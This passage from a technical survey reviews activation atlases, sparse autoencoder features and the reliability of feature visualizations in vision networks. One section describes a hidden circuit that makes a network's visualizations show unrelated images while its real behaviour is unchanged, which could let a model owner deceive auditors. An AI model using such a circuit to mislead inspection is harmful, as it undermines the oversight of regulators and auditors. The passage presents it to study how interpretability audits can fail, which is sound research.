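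The second success rate is higher partly because a patch needs to succeed in only one of several placements. The test is still better evidence than the pictures alone, because the atlas led to predictions about the network that could have failed. The paper reports that not every comparison reveals such a patch, that the test covered only one network, and that patches optimized directly to fool a network work far more reliably.

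The test also gives little evidence about whether atlas directions are better than neurons. Nobody compared these patches with ones suggested by pictures of single neurons, or by someone who had only looked at photographs of sharks and whales. A picture of a neuron that responds to both stitching and teeth might have led to the same baseball patch.

### What the averages leave out

An atlas shows only the combinations of neurons that its sampled photographs activate, so it can miss others that the network can represent. The sample's biases also show up in the pictures. For example, the people in the mixed4c atlas have a uniform skin colour, which the researchers suspect reflects the training data.

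The atlas also doesn't show how activations are built from components. Suppose a layer represents 50 textures and 20 colours independently. A factorization could describe every combination with 70 directions, but an atlas would need 1,000 cells, and the map wouldn't show that red fabric and red fruit share a component. In the dog example, a cell that contains the lawn patch and the paws patch has the average $(1,\ 1.5,\ 3)$, which is one part grass and half a part dog. Its picture would show that mixture without separating the parts. The atlas researchers suspected that matrix factorization might help but did not know how.

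Averaging can also combine dissimilar activations, because UMAP sometimes places them side by side. If a cell contains equal numbers of two perpendicular activations of the same length, their average has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each and is 71% as long. The optimized picture may then show a hybrid that no photograph produces. One could detect such cells by comparing the length of the average activation with the average length of the cell's activations. The two are equal only if all the activations point the same way.

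An activation atlas also depends on the layout algorithm, its settings and the grid. Large grid cells average many activations together, which can hide features. Similar features appear in unrelated places in the atlases of two layers, and atlases of two slightly different networks are hard to compare. A path drawn across the atlas, for instance from a few pieces of fruit to many, is smooth on the plane, but its route through activation space is unknown.

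### Maps since 2024

Several newer maps keep the two-dimensional layout but change what each point stands for. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) made an atlas for a single feature, which can be a neuron or any other direction. For each image, they multiply the previous layer's activations by the gradient of the feature, entry by entry. The resulting vector shows which neurons raised the feature and which lowered it. From 100,000 ImageNet images, they keep the 10,000 with the longest vectors, arrange those vectors with UMAP and average them within grid cells. They then optimize a picture for each average, ignoring the signs.

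They then run each finished picture through the network and colour its border by how strongly it activates the feature. The 2019 procedure did not include this check. For one InceptionV1 neuron, the ordinary picture of what lowers activation suggested that coarse patterns inhibit it. The atlas showed images that both excite and inhibit the neuron, with the inhibition keeping its activation moderate. But the researchers caution that superposition can produce excitation and inhibition that cancel even in images unrelated to the feature.

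Other maps plot concepts or neurons instead of averaged activations. *Beyond Scalars* (2024) maps the concepts extracted from a vision transformer by their distances from one another. In DINO, a transformer trained without labels, concepts are mostly colours in layer one, mostly textures in layer six, and more abstract in layer eleven. The same distances can link concepts in two networks, which the original atlas could not do.

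*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) returns to single neurons. It takes the 50 photographs that most activate each neuron, describes them with a version of CLIP, and maps the neurons by these descriptions. Neurons with similar top images are close together on the map even if they are rarely active at the same time. However, the map relies on top images, and it is also hard to place a polysemantic neuron on it. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars and the method averages their descriptions into one point, that point may not be near either concept.

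Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, used UMAP to map 32,000 directions from a sparse autoencoder trained on DINOv2, a widely used successor to DINO. Each direction is a weighted average of the centres of activation clusters, so it stays within the range of real activations, like the average in an atlas cell. The map colours each direction by its importance for classification, segmentation and depth estimation. Directions that matter for the same task often lie together. The researchers note that UMAP preserves only local geometry, so distances between far-apart groups mean little.

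Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) also applied the original atlas method to medicine, where experts can judge the pictures. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, they made atlases for UNI, a vision transformer trained on microscope images of tissue. They took one vector per image from layer 14 of 24, arranged the vectors with t-SNE, an alternative to UMAP, and averaged them within the cells of a 10×10 or 20×20 grid. They then minimized the squared distance between the generated picture's activation and the cell's average, instead of using the cosine-weighted objective, so the activation has to match the average in length as well as angle.

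Four pathologists then assigned each picture to a tissue or cancer type. The study reports Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

| What the pathologists labelled | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Real images, nine tissue types | 0.75 |
| Atlas pictures, nine tissue types | 0.58 |
| Pictures optimized for a class score, nine tissue types | 0.31 |
| Atlas pictures, cancers in broad groups (smallest set) | 0.82 |
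| Atlas pictures, eleven separate cancers | 0.11 |

For tissues, the experts agreed more on atlas pictures than on pictures that maximize a class score. One likely reason is that atlas pictures are made to match typical activations, while class-score pictures are made to produce extreme ones. Gustav and colleagues attribute the low agreement on separate cancers to real similarities between the cancers, since experts also agreed less on the real images. Averaging could also have lowered agreement, because an atlas cell that combines several similar cancers has no single correct label. The study did not compare these averages with individual activations or with neurons.

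## How are sparse dictionary features visualized, and are they better than neurons?

Describing a layer in superposition requires more directions than the layer has neurons, with only a few in use for any one image patch. A sparse autoencoder learns such a set of directions, usually called a dictionary. Matrix factorization with a handful of groups doesn't provide this, and neither does an activation atlas. Colin and colleagues (2026) describe sparse autoencoders as the dominant remedy for polysemantic neurons.

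### How the autoencoder builds a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that trains on another network's recorded activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a longer vector $z$, whose entries are the strengths of the dictionary features:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b) + c\big).$$

Here $b$ is a learned offset, $c$ contains one learned constant per feature, and $\sigma$ is an activation function such as ReLU. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction $d_k$ per feature:

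$$\hat h = b + \sum_k z_k\, d_k .$$

Training minimizes

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k |z_k| .$$

The squared error favors accurate reconstruction of $h$, and the penalty favors using few features. Without the penalty, a dictionary at least as large as the layer could reconstruct $h$ perfectly by using the neuron axes as its features, and the objective would not favor any other directions.

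Newer designs often replace the penalty with a fixed limit. A TopK autoencoder keeps the $K$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so a complicated image can use more features than a plain one. A Matryoshka autoencoder arranges its features in nested groups. The smallest group must rebuild the activation as well as it can on its own, and the larger groups add detail.

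The last layer of CLIP ViT-L represents an image with 768 numbers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries for this layer with up to 64 times as many features. Their BatchTopK dictionary of 12,288 features used about 20 per image and reproduced 79% of the variance, so it misses some of what the layer encodes.

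### Encoder output, encoder vector or decoder vector

Each feature has two vectors. The encoder vector $e_k$, which is row $k$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$, is a readout direction, and the decoder vector $d_k$ is an encoding direction. One can therefore make an image for feature $k$ by maximizing

- the encoder's output $z_k$,
- the dot product $h \cdot e_k$, or
- the match between $h$ and $d_k$, by a dot product or a cosine-weighted objective.

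In a ReLU autoencoder, the gradient of $z_k$ with respect to $h$ is $e_k$ when the feature is active and zero when it isn't. Maximizing $z_k$ therefore gives the same gradient as maximizing $h \cdot e_k$, but only when the feature is active. With 20 of 12,288 features active, the average feature is inactive on more than 99.8% of inputs, so an optimizer that starts from noise will often get no gradient from $z_k$. Maximizing $h \cdot e_k$ instead avoids this problem.

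With TopK, an image can score highly on $h \cdot e_k$ and still have $z_k = 0$, because $K$ other features are stronger. Running the finished image through the autoencoder would show whether this happened.

The decoder vector can give a quite different picture. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features with $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. To recover both strengths exactly, the encoder needs $e_1 = (1, -0.75)$ and $e_2 = (0, 1.25)$. Now compare two images as candidates for the picture of feature 1:

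| Objective for feature 1 | Feature 1 at strength 5: $h = (5, 0)$ | Feature 2 at strength 10: $h = (6, 8)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $h \cdot e_1$ | 5 | 0 |
| $h \cdot d_1$ | 5 | 6 |
| $(h \cdot d_1)\cos^2\theta$ | 5 | 2.2 |

Maximizing the plain dot product with the decoder vector $d_1$ selects an image that doesn't contain feature 1. The cosine-weighted objective fixes this, and whitening would too. If the two strengths are uncorrelated, $\Sigma^{-1} d_1$ is proportional to the encoder vector $e_1$, which works well with the dot product. The encoder vector works badly with a cosine, because it has a negative entry and ReLU activations can't point in its direction. Since the decoder vector is added to $b$ rather than to zero, a cosine-weighted objective should measure the angle between $d_1$ and $h - b$.

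If the dictionary's directions barely overlap, $e_k$ and $d_k$ can be nearly parallel, and the choice between them matters little. The directions in real dictionaries often overlap more than this. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of autoencoder on DINOv2, SigLIP and an ordinary vision transformer. Coherence, the similarity of a dictionary's directions to one another, should be low. It was between 0.21 and 0.31 for the ReLU autoencoders but between 0.75 and 1.00 for the other two kinds.

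Published work has no common convention for whether to optimize images along a feature's encoder or decoder direction. CRAFT, which used matrix factorization, optimized along the directions that rebuild the activation, the equivalent of decoder vectors. Colin and colleagues use MACO images that "maximally activate" a dictionary feature, which suggests that they optimize for the encoder direction. The best-known study of dictionary features in InceptionV1 doesn't specify which direction it used.

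### The missing curve detectors

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained autoencoders on five early layers of the network. The dictionaries had two to eight times as many features as the layer or branch they covered had neurons. Gorton took activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph. Because most positions show dull background, Gorton sampled them in proportion to the size of their activation.

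For each feature, Gorton collected dataset examples from ten equal intervals between zero and the feature's maximum activation, to avoid the interpretability illusion that comes from looking only at the images that activate it most. Gorton also made optimized images with the 2017 method, using Lucent. Lucent's copy of InceptionV1 differed slightly from the original in one normalization step, which changed the network's behaviour significantly, so Gorton corrected it first.

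InceptionV1's curve detectors, probably its best-understood neurons, each respond to curved edges of a particular orientation, but some orientations activate none of them. Gorton showed the network synthetic curves of many orientations and radii and recorded how strongly each dictionary feature responded. Some features closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to orientations that the neurons don't cover.

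The dictionaries also split up neurons that had been hard to interpret:

- Neuron 44 in the layer conv2d1 had defied classification. The autoencoder divided it into features for brightness gradients of several orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns, which are small striped patches.
- Neuron 376 in mixed3b responds to boundaries, preferably with fur on one side. The autoencoder seemed to separate a general boundary detector from one specific to fur.
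- Neuron 359 in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder found a feature for each, plus a third that still responded to both.

Gorton suspected that the third feature in the last case, the double curve, was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with higher sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature became weaker and the two single-curve features became stronger. This supports the suspicion, but it also means that the features found depend on the sparsity penalty $\lambda$, which the researcher chooses.

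Gorton shows one feature per layer, with its optimized picture and dataset examples, beside the most similar neuron. The pictures are secondary evidence, since the argument that these features are interpretable relies on the dataset examples and the curve result relies on the synthetic stimuli. Gorton calls the paper a "very early report" of examples and doesn't try to show systematically that they are typical. Without ratings or a random sample of features, the paper shows that some dictionary features are clearer than any single neuron, but not how many.

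In mixed3a and mixed3b, Gorton trained on a single branch (the filters of one window size), assuming that each feature would stay within one branch. But dictionaries trained on all of mixed3b showed that many features spread across branches. Even the feature most specific to the 5×5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) studies this further with TopK-style dictionaries and also reports examples of superposition across layers.

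### Dictionaries for CLIP and DINO

Research on vision transformers has mostly shown people photographs instead of optimized pictures. Pach and colleagues did so for CLIP and SigLIP, and theirs is the most detailed numerical comparison with neurons. Their monosemanticity score measures whether the images that activate a feature resemble one another. They rescale the feature's activations over all images so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. They then average the similarity $s_{nm}$ of every pair of images, weighting each pair by the product of its two rescaled activations:

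$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \ne m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \ne m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}.$$

The similarity comes from a separate image network, usually DINOv2. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. But the reported scores reach 1.00, which a feature that is silent on most images could not do under the printed formula.)

These are the results for the last layer of CLIP, with Matryoshka dictionaries:

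| | Neurons | Dictionary as large as the layer | 4 times as large | 64 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Average score | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Average score, judged by CLIP instead of DINOv2 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

About 90% of the features in the smallest dictionary scored higher than the neurons. Since that dictionary has no more features than the layer has neurons, the improvement must come from the sparsity rule.

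Much of this large gap comes from how the score weights images for neurons. Suppose a neuron's activations over 50,000 images follow a bell curve around zero. After rescaling, an average image has a weight of about 0.5, and the 16 strongest images together carry roughly 0.06% of the total weight. The score is then the average similarity of arbitrary photographs. A neuron whose 16 strongest images all showed koalas would still score about 0.01. In every layer tested, the best and worst neurons both score 0.01, which fits this explanation. A dictionary feature is zero on most images, so its score depends only on images that activate it.

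The score captures a real difference, since dictionary features respond selectively and these neurons respond a little to everything. It doesn't show that the neurons' top-activating or optimized images are less coherent. These "neurons" are also coordinates of the residual stream or of a linear output layer. They have no activation function, so the usual argument for a privileged basis doesn't apply to them, and the comparison is weak evidence about feed-forward neurons in the same model or neurons in a convolutional network.

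Pach and colleagues checked the score against the judgments of 71 participants, who saw the top 16 images for each of two units and chose the more focused set. Participants agreed with the score in 79% of cases, but in only 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1. In layer 11, the average dictionary feature scored between 0.03 and 0.06, so its advantage over the average neuron was less than 0.1, within the range where participants barely agreed with the score. The study doesn't report how often people preferred a dictionary feature to a neuron.

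Another experiment tested whether the decoder vectors affect a model's output. The researchers attached a dictionary to the CLIP encoder inside LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, and fixed one feature at a high value in every patch. When they fixed a "pencil" feature this way, LLaVA responded to a request for a love poem about a blank white image with text about pencils. They also raised 1,000 features one at a time and asked for a one-word description of the white image. The word's average similarity to the feature's top images rose from 0.212 to 0.259, on a scale where matching pairs score 0.283 and random pairs 0.185. Later parts of the system can therefore use the meaning these directions carry.

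In the 2026 study by Colin and colleagues, participants saw an optimized picture for each feature, together with nine photographs and heatmaps. The features came from DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP, SigLIP and two supervised transformers. The study compares the models using only their dictionary features, so it provides no figure for neurons.

Attention in a transformer mixes information across the whole image, so a patch's vector may reflect something far from the patch. This can make dataset examples misleading, a problem that rarely matters for convolutional networks. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) points out that showing top-activating images or patches works only for spatially localized features, and it reports features that are not localized.

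*Into the Rabbit Hull*, by Fel and colleagues, reports that classification with its DINOv2 dictionary relies on "Elsewhere" detectors, which respond to the parts of an image outside an object when the object is present. The patches that most strongly activate an "Elsewhere" detector for rabbits might all show grass, so a viewer would label it a grass detector. An optimized image could reveal the rabbit if the objective covers only one position, leaving the optimizer free to draw a rabbit next to it. Averaging the objective over all positions would make this harder.

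The same study found that other tasks use other families of features. Segmentation depends on features for boundaries, and depth estimation depends on three families of cues that are available to a single eye. Some features belong to register tokens, which are extra vectors that don't correspond to any image patch. These features capture properties of the whole scene, such as lighting or motion blur. It's hard to imagine an optimized image or a single patch that would convincingly show motion blur.

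### Scores that disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues tried to measure interpretability without relying on image similarity. They divided each photograph into a 4×4 grid and used one model to caption each square. A language model was then given the captions and the activations of one dictionary feature, and it produced a proposed description of what the feature responds to. The language model used this description to predict the feature's activations on other images. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

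All 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and dataset reproduced the activations well, explaining at least 89% of the variance, but their average caption-based scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The caption-based score didn't correlate with the monosemanticity score, and most of the standard measures didn't correlate with one another as expected. A user survey of two features offers modest support for the caption-based score, which correlated with participants' scores at 0.62 over 14 images, with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87.

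These results may understate how well sparse dictionaries can work, because many of the dictionaries tested were not very sparse. Half of all features were active at once in the ReLU dictionaries and about a fifth in the TopK ones, compared with at most 38 of 7,680, or 0.5%, in the dictionaries that Colin and colleagues used. A dictionary with half its features active is unlikely to separate concepts cleanly. Only the autoencoders based on matching pursuit, which add features one at a time, had a comparable density, at 0.8%. They also had the highest caption-based scores for two of the three networks, with averages between 0.28 and 0.43 for DINOv2 and the ordinary transformer.

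### Different runs, different dictionaries

If the features are properties of the network, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same ones. But Korznikov and colleagues list sensitivity to initialization and training settings as a known weakness of sparse autoencoders, citing work on language models in which autoencoders trained on the same data learned different features.

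A sparse autoencoder's features may not match the network's own, partly because the training objective rewards short descriptions. Suppose a layer represents "red" and "car" along perpendicular directions, each at strength 1 in a photograph of a red car. Separate features for the two incur a sparsity penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$. A single feature along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ reconstructs the same activation at strength $\sqrt2$, for a penalty of about 1.41. Under a TopK rule, it uses one of the $K$ allowed active features instead of two. Adding a "red car" feature to a large dictionary therefore improves the objective even if the network computes nothing with that combination. There are far more such combinations than the dictionary can hold, and which ones the autoencoder learns can depend on its random initialization.

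Training may also stop before the directions have moved far. Korznikov and colleagues observed that the loss levels off early, while the decoder vectors are still near their random starting points. If two runs pull a feature toward the same true direction until its cosine with that direction is 0.6, but the rest of each vector stays near its own unrelated starting point, the two learned vectors have a cosine of only about $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$ with each other. A stability test would count them as different features, although both detect the same thing.

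One response, from Fel and colleagues in *Archetypal SAE* (2025), is to require each decoder vector to be a weighted average of real activations. A relaxed version allows small departures. A random starting vector doesn't meet this requirement, so training can't leave a decoder vector near its starting point. The restriction should also help visualization, since an optimizer can more easily reach a direction that lies among real activations. On pictures of rabbits, the relaxed version found separate features for ears, face, body and paws, with finer structure than an unrestricted TopK dictionary. This comparison relied on examples. Also, a dictionary that comes out the same on every training run could still be wrong, for instance if it always merges "red" and "car".

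Instability also doesn't prove that individual features are meaningless. If a layer contains more features than the dictionary can hold, two runs may each find a different real subset. A cautious researcher could visualize only features that match across runs more closely than chance predicts. In a space of 768 dimensions, the closest of 7,680 random directions has a cosine of about 0.14 with any given vector, so a match of 0.8 is well above chance.

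### Random baselines

Untrained networks can also yield features that look interpretable, as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found for language models and others found for vision. Random weights preserve some of the structure in the inputs, so photographs with similar colours produce similar activations. A dictionary can recover these similarities even though the network has learned nothing.

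In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues first tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features were known. Each activation was a sum of about 20 out of 3,200 features in a 100-dimensional space. They counted a feature as recovered if a learned direction had a cosine above 0.8 with it. When all features were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs reproduced about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200). The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were far more common than others, as in real data, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs between 7% and 9%, almost exclusively the most common features. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations reasonably well even when thousands of the directions it provides for visualization are wrong.

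For real activations, they used the language model Gemma-2-2B and froze parts of the autoencoder at random values:

| JumpReLU autoencoder, about 160 active features | Variance reproduced |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% |
| Decoder vectors stay within a cosine of 0.8 of random ones | 79% |
| Encoder vectors random and frozen | 60% |
| Decoder vectors random and frozen | 58% |

The near-random version also nearly matched the trained one in interpretability and in tests of detecting and editing concepts. The completely frozen versions did worse, especially the one with a frozen encoder. That version is the most relevant to visualization because each of its features responds along a random direction, and only the threshold is learned. Scoring these features is close to repeating the 2013 comparison of random directions with a modern measure. About 30% of them scored above 0.7 for interpretability,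 while fully trained features averaged 0.90. Random directions are therefore sometimes interpretable, but much less often than trained ones.

Training a dictionary with a frozen, random decoder shows why the choice of optimization target matters. The encoder still learns, so a feature's top examples can be coherent even though its decoder vector is random. An image optimized for $h \cdot e_k$ might match those examples, but one optimized for $d_k$ would show a random direction. Coherent top examples therefore don't show that a picture of the decoder vector is meaningful.

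Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not as a rejection of the method. They propose that a new design should clearly beat the frozen baselines. The same test would be useful for optimized pictures, with raters who don't know whether each picture comes from a trained dictionary, a frozen one or a neuron.

### Features that need more than one direction

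Every method so far assumes that a feature is a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found counterexamples in language models in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the days of the week in order around one circle and the months around another. Experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B showed that these models use the circles to answer questions such as which day is two days after Monday.

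By their definition, a plane is reducible, and so doesn't count as one two-dimensional feature, if some rotation splits it into two statistically independent parts, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that are never active together, as breeds of dog might be. A circle can't be split either way. Under any rotation, knowing one coordinate narrows the other to at most two values, so the coordinates aren't independent, and both are usually non-zero.

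Sparse autoencoders represent such a circle by covering it with many directions. Two perpendicular directions could describe every point, but both would usually have to be active. With eight directions spaced 45 degrees apart, every point is within 22.5 degrees of one of them, so one active feature captures at least 85% of the point's squared length. With sixteen evenly spaced directions, it captures at least 96%. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped dictionary features whose directions have high cosine similarity and examined each group as a whole.

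This suggests another interpretation of the missing curve detectors. A curve's orientation varies continuously and returns to its starting value after a full turn. If InceptionV1 represents orientation as a circle or other closed loop, the new detectors may be additional points on that loop rather than separate features missing from the neurons. A larger dictionary would then find still more of them. Gorton's tuning curves fit both interpretations. To distinguish them, one could move gradually from one detector's direction to the next and check whether the intermediate directions respond just as cleanly to intermediate orientations.

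Fel and colleagues found that DINOv2 compresses information about a patch's position into two dimensions. They also propose a more general alternative to single directions, in which each patch vector is a sum of several mixtures. For example, one mixture might lie between a few animal landmarks such as "rabbit", another between colours such as "brown", and another between textures such as "fluffy". A concept is then a region of activation space. They derive the idea partly from how attention works, since each attention head outputs a weighted average. Their evidence is consistent with the idea, but they do not claim to have settled the question.

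If each activation is a sum of mixtures, one from each group of landmarks, optimized pictures have a systematic bias. A dot product over the possible activations is always highest at a corner, where each mixture is a single landmark, so the picture never shows the mixtures in between. Because the mixtures add up, the optimizer picks the best landmark in each group separately. Suppose a direction scores 0.9 for "rabbit" and 0.2 for "horse", but 0.06 for "fluffy" and 0.05 for "smooth". The picture would show a fluffy rabbit, although texture barely affects the score.

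Several pictures can show what a single one leaves out. If $u$ and $w$ are perpendicular directions that span a circular feature, one can optimize an image for

$$v(t) = u\cos t + w \sin t$$

at a series of angles $t$. For curve detectors, the pictures should show a curve that turns steadily with $t$.

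## Can the picture of a direction be trusted?

People use the picture of a direction $v$ to support three claims: that the picture strongly activates $v$, that it shows what photographs scoring high on $v$ have in common, and that the network uses $v$ to compute its output. One of these claims can be true when another is false. For example, an optimizer can find an image that strongly activates a random vector even if nothing later in the network depends on that vector.

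An easy check is to run the finished image through the network and compare its activation $h \cdot v$ with those of real photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) observed that optimized images usually activate a unit much more than photographs do. But Görgün and colleagues found that, for neurons in ResNet50, images made with the 2017 recipe scored clearly below the 50 photographs that activated the neuron most. A low score means the optimizer stopped well short of the maximum, while a very high score means the image puts the network in a state that photographs never produce.

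### A network altered to give false pictures

Geirhos and colleagues call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test images. They did this in InceptionV1 by adding a small circuit.

Let $F$ be the activation of a unit that responds to feathers, and $D$ that of a unit that responds to donuts. The goal is a new unit $A$ that responds to feathers in photographs but whose optimized picture shows a donut. The researchers trained a classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, and connected it through two intermediate units:

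$$B = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE), \qquad C = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(F - k(1-E)\big), \qquad A = B + C,$$

where $k$ is larger than any activation. For a photograph, $E = 1$, so $B$ is zero and $A = F$. For a synthetic image, $E = 0$, so $C$ is zero and $A = D$. Feature visualization starts from noise, which the classifier labels synthetic, so the optimizer climbs toward a donut from the first step.

The classifier was right on 99.49% of held-out images. Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the last layer such a circuit, which replaced each unit's picture with that of the unit 100 places away. The network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make a unit's picture show the Mona Lisa by replacing $D$ with a filter set to a fixed pattern.

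Their other method needs no classifier. They added a term to each unit in a layer of ResNet-50. The term stays at zero unless the activation goes beyond what natural images reach. Optimized pictures go beyond that range, so the added term determines what they show. All 512 units in the layer then had nearly identical pictures, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Both methods require access to the network's weights, and there is no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce a detector for synthetic images. Geirhos and colleagues present the circuits mainly as a proof of concept. But they also conclude that a regulator auditing a network someone else trained should not rely on these pictures, because a company could use such a circuit to hide what its model does.

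### Do pictures and photographs take the same route?

The circuit works because photographs and synthetic images pass through different units. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in an unaltered InceptionV1. They made pictures for the class outputs, where the right answer is known, and compared the activations in every earlier layer using a rank correlation $\rho$. They then rescaled the result:

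$$s = \frac{\rho_{\text{picture, same class}} - \rho_{\text{different classes}}}{\rho_{\text{same class}} - \rho_{\text{different classes}}}.$$

The last two correlations compare photographs with photographs. A value of 1 means that a picture of a cat produces activations in a layer that are as similar to those from cat photographs as the cat photographs' activations are to one another. A value of 0 means that its activations are no more similar to those from cat photographs than the activations from a photograph of an airplane or a pizza are.

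For roughly the first two thirds of the network, the similarity was close to 0. It rose in the last third, but Geirhos and colleagues caution that similar activations there could still come from different routes through the network. They accept that a picture may differ from photographs in low-level features such as texture. But the mismatch continued into layers that are supposed to respond to parts of objects, where a good picture of a cat should produce activations similar to those for a photograph of a cat.

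Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. That conclusion is broader than their test, which covered only class outputs in one network and pictures made with the 2017 recipe. The newer methods, MACO and VITAL, might do better. VITAL would probably do so partly because it is designed to fit the picture's activations to those of photographs. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that a high score on the test is only a minimum requirement. They recommend using the pictures to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining the pictures with other evidence such as dataset examples.

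Making pictures look more natural can introduce other errors. Some recent methods search for text prompts that make an image generator produce images that activate a given unit or direction. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that converting an image into a prompt loses information, and that more is lost for units inside the network. The loss is presumably greatest for directions that represent something without a name.

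### What a maximum leaves open

Even a perfect optimizer finds only the image with the highest activation. Suppose a unit's activation depends on two things, a dog's snout ($x_1$) and grass ($x_2$), each between 0 and 1. Consider two possible units:

$$f(x) = 0.9\,x_1 + 0.1\,x_2, \qquad g(x) = 0.1\,x_1 + 0.9\,x_2 .$$

Both $f$ and $g$ reach their maximum of 1 when snout and grass are fully present, and their minimum of 0 when both are absent. Their pictures are therefore identical, and a viewer can't tell from them whether they show a snout detector or a grass detector, even though a photograph of a snout without grass scores 0.9 on $f$ and 0.1 on $g$.

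Geirhos and colleagues prove this in general. They treat a unit as a function $f$ from images to activations. A viewer sees the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two values, and must predict $f(x)$ for a new image $x$. Someone who ignores the images and always guesses the midpoint of the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. They prove that no method of interpreting the images can guarantee a smaller worst-case error, because for every such function there is another with the same extreme images and very different values on other images. This holds for neural networks, including trained ones, and even for functions that only rise with each input.

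The viewer also cannot be sure whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum, unless the function is known to change slowly or is very simple, such as a straight line in one variable. Only the very simple functions allow more precise predictions.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that would hold even in the worst case, but it does not show that pictures are usually misleading. It also assumes that the viewer sees only the two extremes, while a researcher can look at photographs with intermediate activations or optimize several different pictures. Experiments are needed to find out how much people learn from the pictures.

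### What people can predict from the pictures

In the two-photograph task of Borowski and colleagues, people predicted a channel's activations better from photographs than from optimized pictures. People did not do significantly better on channels chosen for their clear pictures than on randomly chosen ones, so the gap is not due to an unlucky sample of channels.

The study left open whether optimized pictures are better at separating causes from correlations. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with 323 crowdworkers and two experts. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit in InceptionV1 and covered a different square in each of two copies. One square lowered the unit's activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants picked the copy they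 thought activated the unit more. A viewer who knows that a unit responds to a dog's eyes, and not to the whole head, should do well.

Crowdworkers were right 67% of the time with optimized pictures and 66–67% of the time with the alternatives, including photographs, a mixture of photographs and pictures, and photographs blurred except at the most important patch. Without any reference images they were right 60% of the time, probably because covering the main object is often a good guess. The two experts, who had designed the study, performed at about the same level. So the pictures help a little, but these results show no sign of the causal advantage often claimed for them.

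Newer networks are no easier to interpret. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the two-photograph task on 767 units from nine networks, with more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 crowdworkers. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformer were slightly harder.

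Photographs were more helpful than optimized pictures in every comparison the study made. The study did not use optimized pictures for vision transformers, for which the researchers knew of no generally accepted method. The pictures were more helpful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary one, but photographs still worked better. The study assumes that features line up with individual units, so it may underestimate how interpretable the networks are along other directions.

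Those results used the photographs with the highest and lowest activations, which makes the task as easy as possible. For an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained as part of CLIP, the researchers also tested photographs from less extreme parts of the activation range. At the 99th percentile, accuracy with optimized pictures as references fell almost to chance. Accuracy with photographs as references also fell sharply, and it fell further at the 95th percentile. The activations tapered off smoothly, without a separate peak at the top, so the harder photographs were not obviously a different kind of image. People who seem to understand a unit from its strongest examples may understand little about how it behaves on the other 99% of photographs.

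Colin and colleagues found, using uninformative references, that part of the accuracy on the easy task also comes from ruling out the wrong answer. They avoided this problem by asking people to click where a dictionary feature would be active in a new photograph. People scored 86 for an ordinary vision transformer and 71 for DINOv2, where chance is 50, yet they were slightly more confident when they described DINOv2's features (3.68 against 3.61 on a five-point scale). Feeling sure about a feature's meaning is therefore poor evidence of having understood it. People did better with networks whose features are active in small regions of an image, and a network's accuracy on other tasks did not predict how well they did. Because people saw photographs and heatmaps along with each optimized picture, the tests don't show how much the picture contributed.

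### What automated scores add

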